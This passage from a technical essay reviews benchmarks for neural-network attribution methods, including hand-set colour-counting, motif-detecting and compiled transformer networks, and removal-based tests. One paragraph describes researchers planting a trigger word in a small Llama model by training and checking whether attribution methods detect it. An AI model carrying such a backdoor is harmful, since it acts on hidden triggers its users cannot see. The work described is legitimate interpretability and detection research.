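Two properties of this design determine the answer key. Adding a coloured pixel to the background, or removing one, always changes the output (sensitivity), and always by the same amount (symmetry). Every coloured pixel is therefore relevant, and equally so. The key assigns 1 to pixels of the winning colour and 0 to the background. Pixels of the other colours get −1, because adding more of them would bring another colour closer to winning.

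Both properties hold exactly for the counts, but not for the probability. Suppose the winning colour has 50 more pixels than the second colour and 100 more than the third. Removing a pixel of the second colour changes the winner's probability about e⁵⁰ times as much as removing a pixel of the third, and both changes are too small to register in ordinary computer arithmetic. Before the softmax, pixels of other colours don't affect the winner's count. The −1 for every rival pixel is therefore a simplification, even though the designers know every weight.

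### Equal pixels, unequal scores

By the pass mark of Zhang and colleagues, most methods could pass or fail depending on their settings:

| Method | Setting | F1 of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | sign ignored | yes |
| DeepSHAP | positive and negative pixels scored separately | no |
| Integrated gradients, occlusion | black baseline | no |
| Integrated gradients, occlusion | background colour as baseline | yes |
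| LIME | patches from the Felzenszwalb algorithm | no |
| LIME | patches from the Quickshift algorithm | yes, but below 0.6 |
| LIME | patches from the Segment Anything Model | yes, and above 0.6 |
| Grad-CAM, IBA, ExPerturb | positive pixels only, blurred mask | yes |

IBA limits the information passing through an inner layer to what the prediction needs. ExPerturb searches for an image region that preserves the output. Like Grad-CAM, both produce smooth maps that show only positive evidence, so the testers scored all three methods on an easier task.

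DeepSHAP found the coloured pixels but gave them inconsistent signs. Two neighbouring pixels of the same colour add the same amount to the same count, yet one could get a positive score and the other a negative one. A user would wrongly conclude that part of a patch counted for the prediction and part of it against. DeepSHAP also gave mixed signs to similar neighbouring pixels in a photograph classified by an ordinary trained network, though the correct attributions for that network are unknown.

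DeepSHAP's black baseline may be part of the problem. The main version of the colour counter imitates trained networks' unpredictable responses to unfamiliar inputs. Extra channels switch on for any colour that is neither the background nor one of the colours to be counted, and random connections carry their signals into the counting layers. Black switches these channels on, even though it looks almost the same as the dark grey background. When the baseline is black, two pixels of the same colour are no longer interchangeable.

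Integrated gradients and occlusion both failed with the black baseline and passed with the true background. Removal tests that fill pixels with black have the same problem. The designers of this network can look up which colour represents "nothing there". Black or zero is the usual default for ordinary networks, even though nobody can look this up for them.

A simpler network counts the white pixels in a black-and-white image and outputs the remainder after division by 30. Black is the true background here, and integrated gradients, DeepSHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation scored almost perfectly. But the answer key is questionable for some images. With 90 white pixels the output is 0, the same as for an all-black image, so a method that satisfies completeness must give scores that sum to 0. If it also treats equal pixels equally, every score is 0. The key marks all 90 pixels as relevant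 because removing any one of them changes the remainder to 29, which is also correct but under a different definition of importance.

### One behaviour at a time

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) borrowed unit tests from software engineering, where programmers check one small function at a time. Each of their networks for tabular data has weights set by hand to isolate one behaviour, such as one feature cancelling another. They derive most of the correct scores by setting features to a baseline, usually zero, and recording how the output changes. The table shows each method's mean squared error, where 0 is best.

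| Behaviour | Input times gradient | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | Shapley sampling | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancellation | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.470 | 0.179 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.073 | 0.128 | 0.099 |
| A zero that matters | 11.899 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logical AND | 0.094 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.355 | 0.064 |
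| Logical OR | 3.287 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.352 | 0.064 |

Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values by adding features in random orders. KernelSHAP estimates them by fitting a linear model, much as LIME does, and both methods perform poorly when the network is far from linear.

The cancellation unit shows how a gradient can miss an effect. Lee and colleagues give the example of a normal temperature, which suggests a low risk of death unless the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever. A unit of this kind could compute ReLU(x − 1000c), where c = 1 cancels x. At x = 4 and c = 1, the output is 0. On the straight line from zero to this input, x and c grow together, so the sum inside the ReLU is negative and the gradient is 0 all along the line. Integrated gradients therefore gives both features a score of 0, even though c cancels x.

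But the size of the errors also depends on the order in which inputs are removed to compute the answer key. For cancellation, the key's scores come from removing c first, which raises the output from 0 to 4, and then x, which lowers it back to 0. The correct scores are therefore −4 for c and 4 for x. Exact Shapley values average over both orders and give −2 and 2, so they count as wrong.

For interactions, the key is calculated by removing the features in the opposite order from the cancellation unit. Suppose x has a weight of 1 when c = 0 and 3 when c = 1, so the output is 6 at x = 2 and c = 1. Removing x first gives x all 6, and removing c then changes nothing, leaving c with 0. Removing c first would have given c a score of 4 and x a score of 2. The exact Shapley values are 4 for x and 2 for c, which again count as wrong. Much of the error of Shapley sampling on these two units may therefore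 come from how the key is defined, not from a failure to describe the network.

The unit for zeros that matter has a similar problem. It represents cases such as a heart rate of zero, where the zero is important information, and Lee and colleagues write that such a feature should ideally get a non-zero score. But they calculate the correct scores by comparing each feature with a baseline of zero, so a feature that is already zero has a correct score of 0. The near-perfect results in that row therefore don't show that the methods can recognise an important zero. Input times gradient does have a large error under this definition, which Lee and colleagues attribute to gradients describing only small changes around the input.

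Their most useful finding is that DeepLIFT, as implemented in the popular attribution library Captum, gives credit to features that have no effect on the output. In the "uncertainty" unit, some features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they don't affect the probabilities after the softmax. A correct method should assign them zero attribution, but Captum's DeepLIFT had a mean squared error of 62.9 on these features.

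Under DeepLIFT's original design, users should explain the class scores before the softmax, then normalise the contributions by subtracting each feature's average contribution over all classes. If a feature adds 5 to every class, this leaves 0. Captum instead normalised when a user explained the probabilities, but not when a user explained the class scores. Lee and colleagues got an error of 0.991 when they switched to the class scores, and 0 when they also added the normalisation. Because they knew the right answer, they could trace the bad score to the code and correct it.

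### Chemical motifs in real molecules

The networks so far work on artificial inputs. Matuszek and colleagues combined hand-set weights with real molecules in WOMBAT, a set of 14 graph neural networks that each detect one chemical motif. The input gives the element of each atom other than hydrogen, the number of hydrogens attached to it, and the type of each bond. An atom i sends its neighbour j the message

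message = ReLU(xᵢ · W_from) × ReLU(xⱼ · W_to) × ReLU(eᵢⱼ · W_edge)

where xᵢ and xⱼ describe the two atoms and eᵢⱼ describes the bond. Because the three factors are multiplied, the message is zero unless the sender, the receiver and the bond all fit the pattern. The receiving atom adds up its messages and a negative constant, which lets it count. For example, ReLU(sum − 3) is positive only if at least four neighbours fit.

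One of the simplest motifs is a carbon with one hydrogen, a double bond to oxygen and a bond to some other atom, as in aldehydes. A single layer checks for the double bond and the other bond separately, and the network outputs "present" if any carbon passes both checks. The largest motif takes seven layers. None of the motifs contains a ring, because standard networks of this type can't detect rings in general.

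Matuszek and colleagues tested the networks on molecules from PubChem, a public chemical database. For each motif, they took up to five million molecules that contain it, up to five million that don't, and up to five million near misses that share at least half of its local structure. They tested each network on more than five million molecules without its motif, and none of the networks made a mistake.

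This is strong evidence that the networks don't report motifs that are absent. The evidence that they never miss a motif is weaker for rare motifs, since PubChem had only 24 examples of one and 34 of another. But the known weights give a second reason for confidence, which no test of a trained network can provide.

The answer key marks every atom in every copy of the motif. Seven explanation methods then had to rank these atoms above the rest. Matuszek and colleagues tested each network with two readouts, the final step that combines the atoms into one answer:

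| Method | Mean AUROC, first readout | Mean AUROC, second readout | Motifs with a perfect record, first readout | Motifs with a perfect record, second readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 | 1 | 0 |
| Input times gradient | 0.971 | 0.500 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 | 1 | 11 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 | 2 | 2 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0 | 0 |
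| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 | 0 | 1 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0 | 0 |

A perfect record means an AUROC of 1 on every molecule tested. Shapley sampling and SubgraphX are slow, so they ran on at most 100 molecules per motif, while the other methods ran on up to 10,000. SubgraphX selects one connected part of the molecule. GNNExplainer searches for a small part that preserves the prediction, and PGExplainer trains a second network to score the bonds.

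The methods fail for different reasons. Shapley sampling made more mistakes on larger motifs but improved with more samples, so at least part of its error comes from the approximation. Matuszek and colleagues tried 50,000 combinations of settings for GNNExplainer on one molecule with a simple motif, and none gave a correct explanation.

PGExplainer scores a bond from the final activations of the two atoms it joins. In these networks most final activations are zero, including those of many atoms in the motif, so PGExplainer can't distinguish relevant bonds from irrelevant ones. It did well only on the aldehyde motif, where it learned to detect carbons that pass the first check, for the double bond, and ignored the second, for a bond to another atom. Carbons that pass the first check nearly always pass the second, but formyl anions have the double bond without the other bond, and PGExplainer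 highlighted them too.

### Two readouts that classify identically

The same motif detector gave integrated gradients a perfect record on one motif with the first readout and on eleven with the second, although both versions classified every molecule correctly. Let p be 0 for an atom that doesn't complete the motif and 1 or more for an atom that does. The readouts are:

first: output = largest p of any atom

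second: output = ReLU(1 − product of ReLU(1 − p) over all atoms)

The second output is 1 if any atom has a p of at least 1, because one factor in the product is then 0.

Once the second output reaches 1, raising p further does not change it. At p = 1 the curve has a corner, where software sets the gradient of ReLU to 0. The plain gradient and input times gradient are therefore zero everywhere, which gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Integrated gradients avoids this problem because it starts from a baseline of zeros and passes through values where the output is still rising.

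The first readout has a different drawback when a molecule contains two copies of the motif. Only one copy can supply the largest p, so the gradient flows back to that copy alone. The key marks both copies, so the map loses points. But either copy is enough for the network to answer "present", so a map that shows one complete copy is not obviously wrong. The same difficulty arises with houses that a network can recognise by their roofs, and setting the weights by hand doesn't remove it. Some of the improvement from 0.971 to 0.999 is due to how the key treats duplicates.

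With the second readout, integrated gradients still ranked some atoms wrongly in 173 of the 1,137 molecules with one of the larger motifs. This motif ends in a nitrogen bonded to three carbons. In the molecule that Matuszek and colleagues analyse, the nitrogen is also bonded to a fourth carbon outside the motif, which scored higher than two atoms in it.

We can follow the cause through the weights. Let α be the fraction of the way from the baseline to the real molecule. Each message is a product of three factors that all shrink by α, so the unit that checks for four carbons computes

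ReLU(4α³ − 3)

The unit's activation stays at 0 until α reaches about 0.91. Just above that point, strengthening any of the four carbons raises the activation, and later layers pass the increase on to the output, so the extra carbon gets credit. But removing that carbon from the real molecule would leave the output at 1, because a separate part of the network handles nitrogens with three carbons.

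Matuszek and colleagues call this attribution unfaithful, which is fair if the only meaningful change is to remove a whole atom. But partly weakening the extra carbon, while leaving the rest of the molecule unchanged, makes the output drop to 0. Integrated gradients correctly describes how the function behaves on such inputs, but an input with 95% of a carbon atom doesn't represent a real molecule.

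### Same rule, spread-out scores

Based on this diagnosis, Matuszek and colleagues designed a second network for the aldehyde motif to make integrated gradients fail. It has six layers instead of one. Four of the extra layers only pass signals along, and only if the atom has a neighbour that is itself bonded to something. Every bonded atom in a real molecule meets this condition, so the new network gives the same answers as the old one.

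Along the path from the baseline, however, the neighbours' features are only partly switched on, and their signals are multiplied into every message. These signals affect how soon the output rises, so integrated gradients gives the neighbours some of the credit. Each extra layer spreads the credit to atoms further away. Integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 molecules for the original network, but in only 7.6% of the molecules tested for the new one. Its mean AUROC was still 0.97, so most of the motif's atoms stayed near the top of the ranking.

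Similar rewrites changed the results for PGExplainer. It explained every molecule perfectly for a two-layer version of the aldehyde detector, which leaves its final signal on a single carbon, but only 5% of them for a three-layer version, which moves that signal to the neighbouring atoms. A ranking of methods on any one of these networks would therefore be weak evidence of how they rank on the others, and Matuszek and colleagues strongly advise against using WOMBAT as a leaderboard.

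They also set the weights of a more conventional graph network, which adds its inputs where the others multiply them. It detects whether a molecule has both a bonded fluorine atom and a carbon double-bonded to oxygen. The best attribution method, the plain gradient, had a mean AUROC of 0.788 and was perfect on 3 of 9,999 molecules. Integrated gradients had a mean AUROC of 0.708.

The scores are low partly because the designers represented oxygen by a row of zeros. With a baseline of zeros, an oxygen atom is then identical to a missing one, so integrated gradients assigns it no attribution. The plain gradient did highlight the oxygen, but only because it responded to the entries for other elements, which Matuszek and colleagues regard as an accident.

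### Known answers inside the network

People who set a network's weights by hand know what its inner parts compute as well as which inputs it uses. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) automates this work for transformers. It is a compiler that takes a short program in RASP, a language designed to match what transformers can compute, and produces the weights of a transformer that runs the program.

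One example computes, at each position in a sequence, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the sequence x, a, c, x the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the operations, here "is this token an x?" followed by "average the answers so far".
2. It lists the values that each operation can produce.
3. It translates each operation separately. Calculations on a single token become feed-forward layers, and operations that combine several tokens become attention heads.
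4. It assigns these parts to layers in an order that respects their dependencies.
5. It gives every variable its own place in the vector that carries information from layer to layer.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The resulting network uses a 14-number vector at each position. One number records whether the position holds an x, and another records the fraction. Researchers can use this layout to check a method meant to find where a network stores information, and Lindner and colleagues suggest testing gradient-based attribution in the same way.

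Compiled networks are wasteful, since each variable has its own space and most weights are zero. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a compression step that represents the vector with fewer numbers. The fraction program needed only 6 numbers instead of 14. But when they compressed a program that sorts numbers, the network remained almost perfectly accurate while its inner activations no longer matched the original's, so even this small amount of training made the answer key unreliable. The compressed network seemed to store each token's target position as a single number instead of switching on one of several slots.

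In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) compromise by training a new transformer while forcing it to keep a known circuit, meaning a set of components that carries out the task. During training, they repeatedly run the network on one input while replacing one component's activation with its activation on another input. The output must then match what the original program would give after the same swap.

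This training alone wasn't enough, because components outside the circuit could still do part of the calculation. The stricter version also swaps those components and penalises any change in the output. Gupta and colleagues produced 86 transformers, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a circuit that other researchers had described in a language model. The weights of these transformers are much more like those of ordinary trained transformers than compiled weights are.

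Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the networks to compare methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). A method that scores connections by their plain gradients did poorly, but a version using integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC. The gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues had trained the networks until they passed every swap test. Similarly, for the second readout in the molecule networks, the plain gradient vanished but integrated gradients did not.

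They write that the absence of a significant difference means the integrated-gradients version is as good as ACDC. A comparison on sixteen networks can't establish that, because it could easily miss a real difference.

The known answer is also less certain than for weights written by hand, because it depends on swap tests over sampled inputs. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero instead of swapping their activations, components outside the circuit did affect the output. Their training allows such a component to contribute a constant, which stays in place after a swap but is removed when the component is set to zero. Whether the component counts as part of the answer again depends on what replaces its activation.

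### How much does it matter that nobody trained these networks?

One objection to hand-set networks is that they are unlike the networks people want to explain, and the colour counter shows how large the difference can be. On the straight line from the grey background to the orange (255, 127, 0), its orange detector stays at 0 for the first 99.7% and then jumps to 1. Software for integrated gradients samples the line at a limited number of points, so it finds no effect unless a point falls in the last 0.3%. A trained network may also have sharp transitions, but there is no reason to expect one this extreme.

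Zhang and colleagues reply that they used conventional layers, irregular weights and a realistic number of parameters, and that their network can imitate unpredictable responses to unfamiliar inputs. They concede that it still doesn't fully resemble a trained network. Matuszek and colleagues make no claim about how often the failures they found occur in practice. Their networks show that a failure is possible and why it happens, but someone else has to judge whether its cause is likely to occur elsewhere.

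Lee and colleagues reply that only synthetic networks are guaranteed to match the answer key, that the behaviours these networks isolate occur in real applications, and that the paper also supplies trained networks for comparison. The third reply is the most informative because the comparison shows which failures also occur in trained networks. On the cancellation unit, integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-set network but only 0.060 on trained ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the conflict over many units, so the gradient rarely vanishes completely. The answer key is less reliable for the trained networks because they were imperfect, but the hand-set unit probably exaggerates the weakness of integrated gradients.

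However, the hand-set network was useful because it was unusual. It exposed a fault in the DeepLIFT library that produced an error of 62.9 on that network but only 0.002 on trained ones, where nobody would have noticed it.

For language models, Lee and colleagues switched from setting weights by hand to planting a trigger through training. They trained a small version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, to respond to the rare word "bumfuzzle" with a single Chinese character. Removing one part of the prompt at a time put all the attribution on the trigger, while Shapley sampling put 67% there and integrated gradients put 4%. But this training had reduced the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from about 50% to 8%. In a more realistic version that kept its mathematical ability, no method put more than 8% of the attribution on the trigger.

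Gupta and colleagues make the strongest claim for tests on small networks. They call their test a worst-case analysis and argue that a method that can't find the right circuit in these networks won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. That claim is too strong, because their networks have unusually small gradients, which alone could make a gradient method fail. Lindner and colleagues are more cautious and treat a test on compiled networks as a minimum requirement, not a full validation.

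An explainer's failure on a test is more useful when people can check for its cause in an ordinary network. PGExplainer failed on the molecules because too many atoms had identical final activations. Someone who plans to use it on a trained network can't look up the right explanation, but can count how many atoms have nearly identical final activations. Matuszek and colleagues suspect that activations become this similar in trained graph networks through oversmoothing, in which repeated message passing makes the atoms' representations more and more alike.

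## Can the right answer be computed by removing features?

Hand-set weights give a reliable answer key, but only for networks that nobody would use in practice. Another approach keeps an ordinary trained network and measures what each part of the input does. The tester removes a part S from the input x, runs the network again and takes the drop in the output as the correct score:

importance of S = f(x) − f(x without S)

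This score describes the network itself, so it doesn't matter whether the network learned the designer's rule or is even accurate. But the tester has to decide what "without S" means, and there is rarely a clean way to remove features from a photograph.

### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, avoid this problem by rendering their own pictures. Each bird has a neutral body with one of 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 6 kinds of wings and 9 tails, which allows 2,592 combinations. Hesse and colleagues picked 50 of these at random as species and rendered 50,000 training pictures with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. To remove a beak, they render the same scene without it, so the picture shows whatever was behind the beak instead of a grey square.

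A bird without a beak would be unfamiliar to a network trained only on complete birds. Half the training pictures therefore had a random number of parts removed, from none to all five. An incomplete bird can fit several species, so its label gives equal probability to every species that has all the remaining parts.

For each of the 500 test pictures, they remove one part at a time and record how far the score of the correct species drops. They then add up the attribution inside each part and compute the rank correlation between the two lists. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. These are the averages for three networks:

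| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

RISE hides random regions of the image many times and scores each pixel by the average output when that pixel is visible. A different method comes first on each network.

The methods were much better at finding the important parts than at ranking them. On ResNet-50, keeping only the parts that integrated gradients marked as important preserved the prediction in 94% of pictures, and removing those parts changed it in 88%, although the rank correlation was only 0.18. The cut-off for "important" was tuned to do well on checks of this kind, which inflates both percentages. Hesse and colleagues conclude that either the methods can't convey relative importance or one score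 per part is too simple a description of the network.

The design of the birds makes the second explanation plausible. Only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts are used as species, so the chance that another species shares the four remaining parts is about 4% when the eyes are missing and 14% when the tail is missing. Any four parts therefore usually identify the species, and a network can be accurate without using the fifth. The drop from removing one part doesn't show what would happen if two or three were removed. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes a simplified network that handles each part separately, which real networks may not do.

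### Silhouettes, outlines and tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the approach to three other kinds of data. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, dropping three species that differed from others only in colour. They then turned each silhouette into a time series by following its outline and recording the distance from the centre at each point. For tables, they used three features that range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and trained a network to predict whether

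0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

The removal rule depends on the type of data. For a silhouette, the tester changes the pixels of the removed part to background. For a time series, the tester removes the part from the picture and traces the outline again. For a table, the tester lowers the feature's value by one step of 0.01.

The rules can disagree even about the same part of the same bird. An eye inside the outline of the head is invisible in a silhouette, but setting its pixels to background leaves a hole in the head, which may well change the output. In the time series, removing that eye does not change the outline, so its importance is exactly zero.

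To score a method, they compare its attribution with the correct scores after scaling each to sum to 1:

similarity = sum over all features of the smaller of the two scores

A perfect match gives 1. The table shows the averages for all nine methods, with a dash where they did not test a method.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
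| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | 0.386 | – |
| T-SHAP, sliding window | – | 0.424 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

T-SHAP adapts Shapley values to stretches of a time series, and LORE fits simple decision rules to the network's behaviour around one input. KernelSHAP probably scores near zero because it treats each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature.

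On silhouettes, LIME has the lowest similarity but the highest score on a variant of AUROC (0.932, compared with 0.500 for the gradient). LIME's patches separate the bird from the background, so LIME finds the bird easily but does not show which part of the bird matters.

The gradient's 0.980 on tables is due more to the removal rule than to the gradient. When a feature moves by only 0.01, the output changes by roughly 0.01 times the gradient, and scaling the scores to sum to 1 cancels the 0.01. The answer key is therefore almost the same as the gradient.

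The function 3a − 2b at a = 1 and b = 2 shows how this affects other methods. Lowering each feature by 0.01 changes the output by 0.03 for a and 0.02 for b, ignoring sign. Occlusion, which sets each feature to zero, changes it by 3 and 4. Scaled to sum to 1, the scores are 0.60 and 0.40 for the small change and 0.43 and 0.57 for occlusion, a similarity of 0.83. Occlusion would lose 0.17 even though its scores are correct under its own definition.

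### Either feature, or both

Interactions between features cause a deeper disagreement, even when everyone uses the same baseline. Take two functions at a = b = 1, with a baseline of zero:

either feature suffices: f = a + b − ab

both features are needed: f = ab

Both functions output 1 at this input and 0 at the baseline. For the "either" function, removing a gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the output doesn't change. The same is true for b. For the "both" function, removing either feature reduces the output to 0.

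Shapley values average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. In the "either" function, the first feature added raises the output by 1 and the second adds nothing. In the "both" function, the reverse happens, so each feature gets ½ in both cases. Integrated gradients gives the same result, because along the line a = b = α the gradient with respect to a is 1 − α for "either" and α for "both", and both average ½.

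| Rule | Either suffices: a, b | Both needed: a, b |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature from the input | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Gradient | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Add one feature to the baseline | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley values | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Integrated gradients | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

Each of these numbers is the correct answer to some question. Removing one feature shows whether the network can do without it, while adding one feature shows whether that feature is enough on its own. Shapley values add up to the total change of 1, whereas the removal scores add up to 0 for one function and 2 for the other. But Shapley values can't distinguish a network that needs both features from one for which either feature is enough. A user who wants to know whether hiding one feature will change a decision needs the removal scores.

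This choice matters most when the evidence is redundant, as with the birds. On the "either" function, a tester who grades by single removal would conclude that Shapley values wrongly give two unimportant features scores of ½ each, while a tester who grades by Shapley values would conclude that removal missed both features.

### Grading a method by its own definition

If the answer key is computed by setting features to zero, occlusion with a zero baseline is correct by definition. Other criteria can favour a method in the same way.

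Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth*, use Shapley values as the correct answer for image classifiers. They estimate these values by sampling, replacing missing pixels with the average pixel value. They select the pixels that a method scores highest or lowest, and compare the method's average score on those pixels with their average Shapley value. Averaging makes the Shapley estimate less noisy, but it lets the method's errors on individual pixels cancel out.

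A method that computed Shapley values exactly, with the same replacement pixels, would match the answer key by definition. They deny that the answer key favours methods based on Shapley values, because layer-wise relevance propagation came closer to the sampled values than DeepSHAP did. This is weak evidence because DeepSHAP only roughly approximates Shapley values.

This kind of test can be informative even when the method can only approximate the criterion. RISE hides regions crudely, while the correct answers for the birds come from rendering the scene again, which nobody can do with an ordinary photograph. Comparing the two shows how well crude removal substitutes for clean removal. The correlations of 0.12 on one network and 0.58 on another suggest that this depends heavily on the network.

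### What takes the place of the missing part

Rendering a new image avoids having to choose a colour for the gap, but the tester still has to choose what to compare the original with, such as the same bird without a beak or with another species' beak.

Suppose a network gives a species 1 point for the right beak, 0 for no beak and −1 for the wrong one. It also gives 1.5 points for the right tail and 0 for a missing or wrong tail. Removing the tail lowers the score by 1.5 and removing the beak lowers it by 1, so the tail counts as more important. If the parts are instead swapped for those of another species, the beak counts as more important, because the wrong beak lowers the score by 2 and the wrong tail by 1.5. Removal is suited to testing how the network handles a hidden beak, but swapping is better for finding what distinguishes two species.

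In photographs, the replacement colour can also determine the result. If removed features are painted black, removing a black beak changes nothing, so its measured importance is zero. An answer key based on removal is therefore as sensitive to the baseline as integrated gradients and occlusion were on the colour-counting network.

### Deleting parts of ordinary photographs

Most tests on photographs don't compute a correct score for each feature. Deletion removes the regions with the highest attribution first and measures the area under the curve of the network's output, where lower is better. Insertion starts from a blank image and reveals regions in the same order, and a higher area is better. Researchers still use both. *Less is More* (2025), for example, tests its new attribution method with them, on the grounds that explanations should be evaluated with objective measures rather than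 by people.

The two can give opposite verdicts. *EvalAttAI* (2023) applied them to three image classifiers and found that the methods ranked best by deletion may be the worst by insertion. Redundant evidence is one possible reason, as a small extension of the "either" function shows:

f = a + b − ab + 0.6c, with a = b = c = 1

Deleting c first lowers the output from 1.6 to 1, while deleting a first doesn't lower it because b is still there. Starting from zero, revealing a first raises the output to 1, while revealing c first raises it only to 0.6. The best order is therefore c, a, b for deletion and a, c, b for insertion. Both tests use the same function and baseline, so neither ranking is a mistake.

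Deletion also produces inputs unlike the training data, so the output may drop only because the image is strange. One remedy, called ROAR, retrains the network on images that already have the top-ranked pixels deleted. But each attribution method then gets its own retrained network, and the shape of the deleted area can reveal the answer, as when a bird-shaped hole shows that the image contained a bird.

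Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, avoid both problems by deleting random patches during training. They divide each photograph into 16 patches and continue training the network with one random patch replaced by zeros in half of the images. The choice of patch doesn't depend on the image or on any attribution method, so it can't reveal the label, and the same network can be used to test every method. They then delete each patch in turn and correlate the drops with the attribution inside the patches, as they did with the birds.

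The extra training hardly changed ResNet-50's accuracy on complete photographs, which went from 76.1% to 76.9%. Its accuracy with the most damaging patch deleted from each photograph rose from 41.9% to 54.0%, so the network became more used to missing patches. It also became a slightly different network. Its probability for the correct class changed by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

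Integrated gradients with random baselines scored highest among the methods that work on any network, but its rank correlation was only 0.25. It did better than the version that uses zeros as the baseline, even though the test itself replaces patches with zeros. Using the same baseline as the test therefore does not guarantee a high score.

BagNet-33, a network designed to be easy to explain, scored 0.797. It classifies small patches separately and combines the evidence linearly, so it closely fits the assumption behind single removal, that each patch's contribution doesn't depend on the others. When that assumption holds, removal and Shapley values agree. The high score may reflect this simple structure as much as a better explanation method. BagNet-33's accuracy is 68.4%, lower than ResNet-50's.

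The choice of replacement had little effect on how the methods ranked. When the network was trained with the same kind of replacement used in the test, rankings from zeros correlated at 0.99 with those from random pixels and 0.96 with those from blurred patches. Skipping this extra training changed the ranking more, but its correlation with the original was still 0.89. These figures are reassuring for tests that delete one patch, but deletion and insertion tests go much further and pass through images that are almost entirely blank.

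### Checking the tests against a known answer

Zhang and colleagues used their colour-counting network to check removal tests. They ranked the attribution methods by F1 against the known answer and by each removal test, then computed the correlation between the rankings. They did this for the version of the network that responds unpredictably to unfamiliar colours and for one that ignores them.

| Removal test | Unpredictable response | Unfamiliar colours ignored |
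|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Sensitivity-N removes random groups of N features and checks whether each group's total attribution matches the change in the output. It agreed best with the known answer in both versions. Insertion was almost unrelated to the known answer when the network responded unpredictably.

All three tests improve when the network ignores unfamiliar colours, which supports the objection that strange inputs distort the results. But insertion reaches only 0.42 even then, so strange inputs can't explain the whole gap. Part of it may arise because F1 is higher when a map gives every relevant pixel the same score, while insertion depends only on how the map ranks the pixels. The correlations come from a few methods and one artificial task, so they don't predict how reliable these tests are on photographs.

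### When keeping more text raises the score

Removing words from text creates similar problems, since a review with half its words missing is not normal English. Soft removal tests use the attribution scores as probabilities instead of deleting a fixed number of words. A token with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of staying, and the test replaces the internal vector of a deleted token with zeros. One such measure, Soft-NS, is

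Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

where D is the distance between the model's next-word probabilities before and after the removal, and D₀ is the distance when every token is deleted. A score of 1 means the prediction survived intact.

There is an easy way to do well on this test, which is to give every token a score close to 1. Hardly anything is then deleted, and the prediction barely changes. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show that the problem affects real comparisons. These are some of their results for a Llama model on film reviews:

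| Attribution | Average number of tokens kept | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention. Value Zeroing measures the effect of blanking one token's representation. Of the eight sets of scores Huang and Chan compared, random scores came second, only because they kept the most text.

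They fix this by making every method keep the same share of the text on average. They raise all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen to give the desired average. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 average 0.53, while their square roots, 0.9 and 0.5, average 0.70. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the gaps between their scores change, so the test no longer evaluates the exact scores a user would see.

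After this correction, random scores had the lowest average Soft-NS over five datasets, on both Llama and Mistral, another open-weight model. The correction was less successful for the companion measure, Soft-NC, which removes the high-scoring tokens and gives a higher score when the prediction changes more. Random scores still beat three of the eight real methods on Llama and two on Mistral. Those methods may be poor, or the test may not be able to identify good ones. Huang and Chan concede that text with blanked vectors may still differ from the model's usual input.

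### Which words count as causes?

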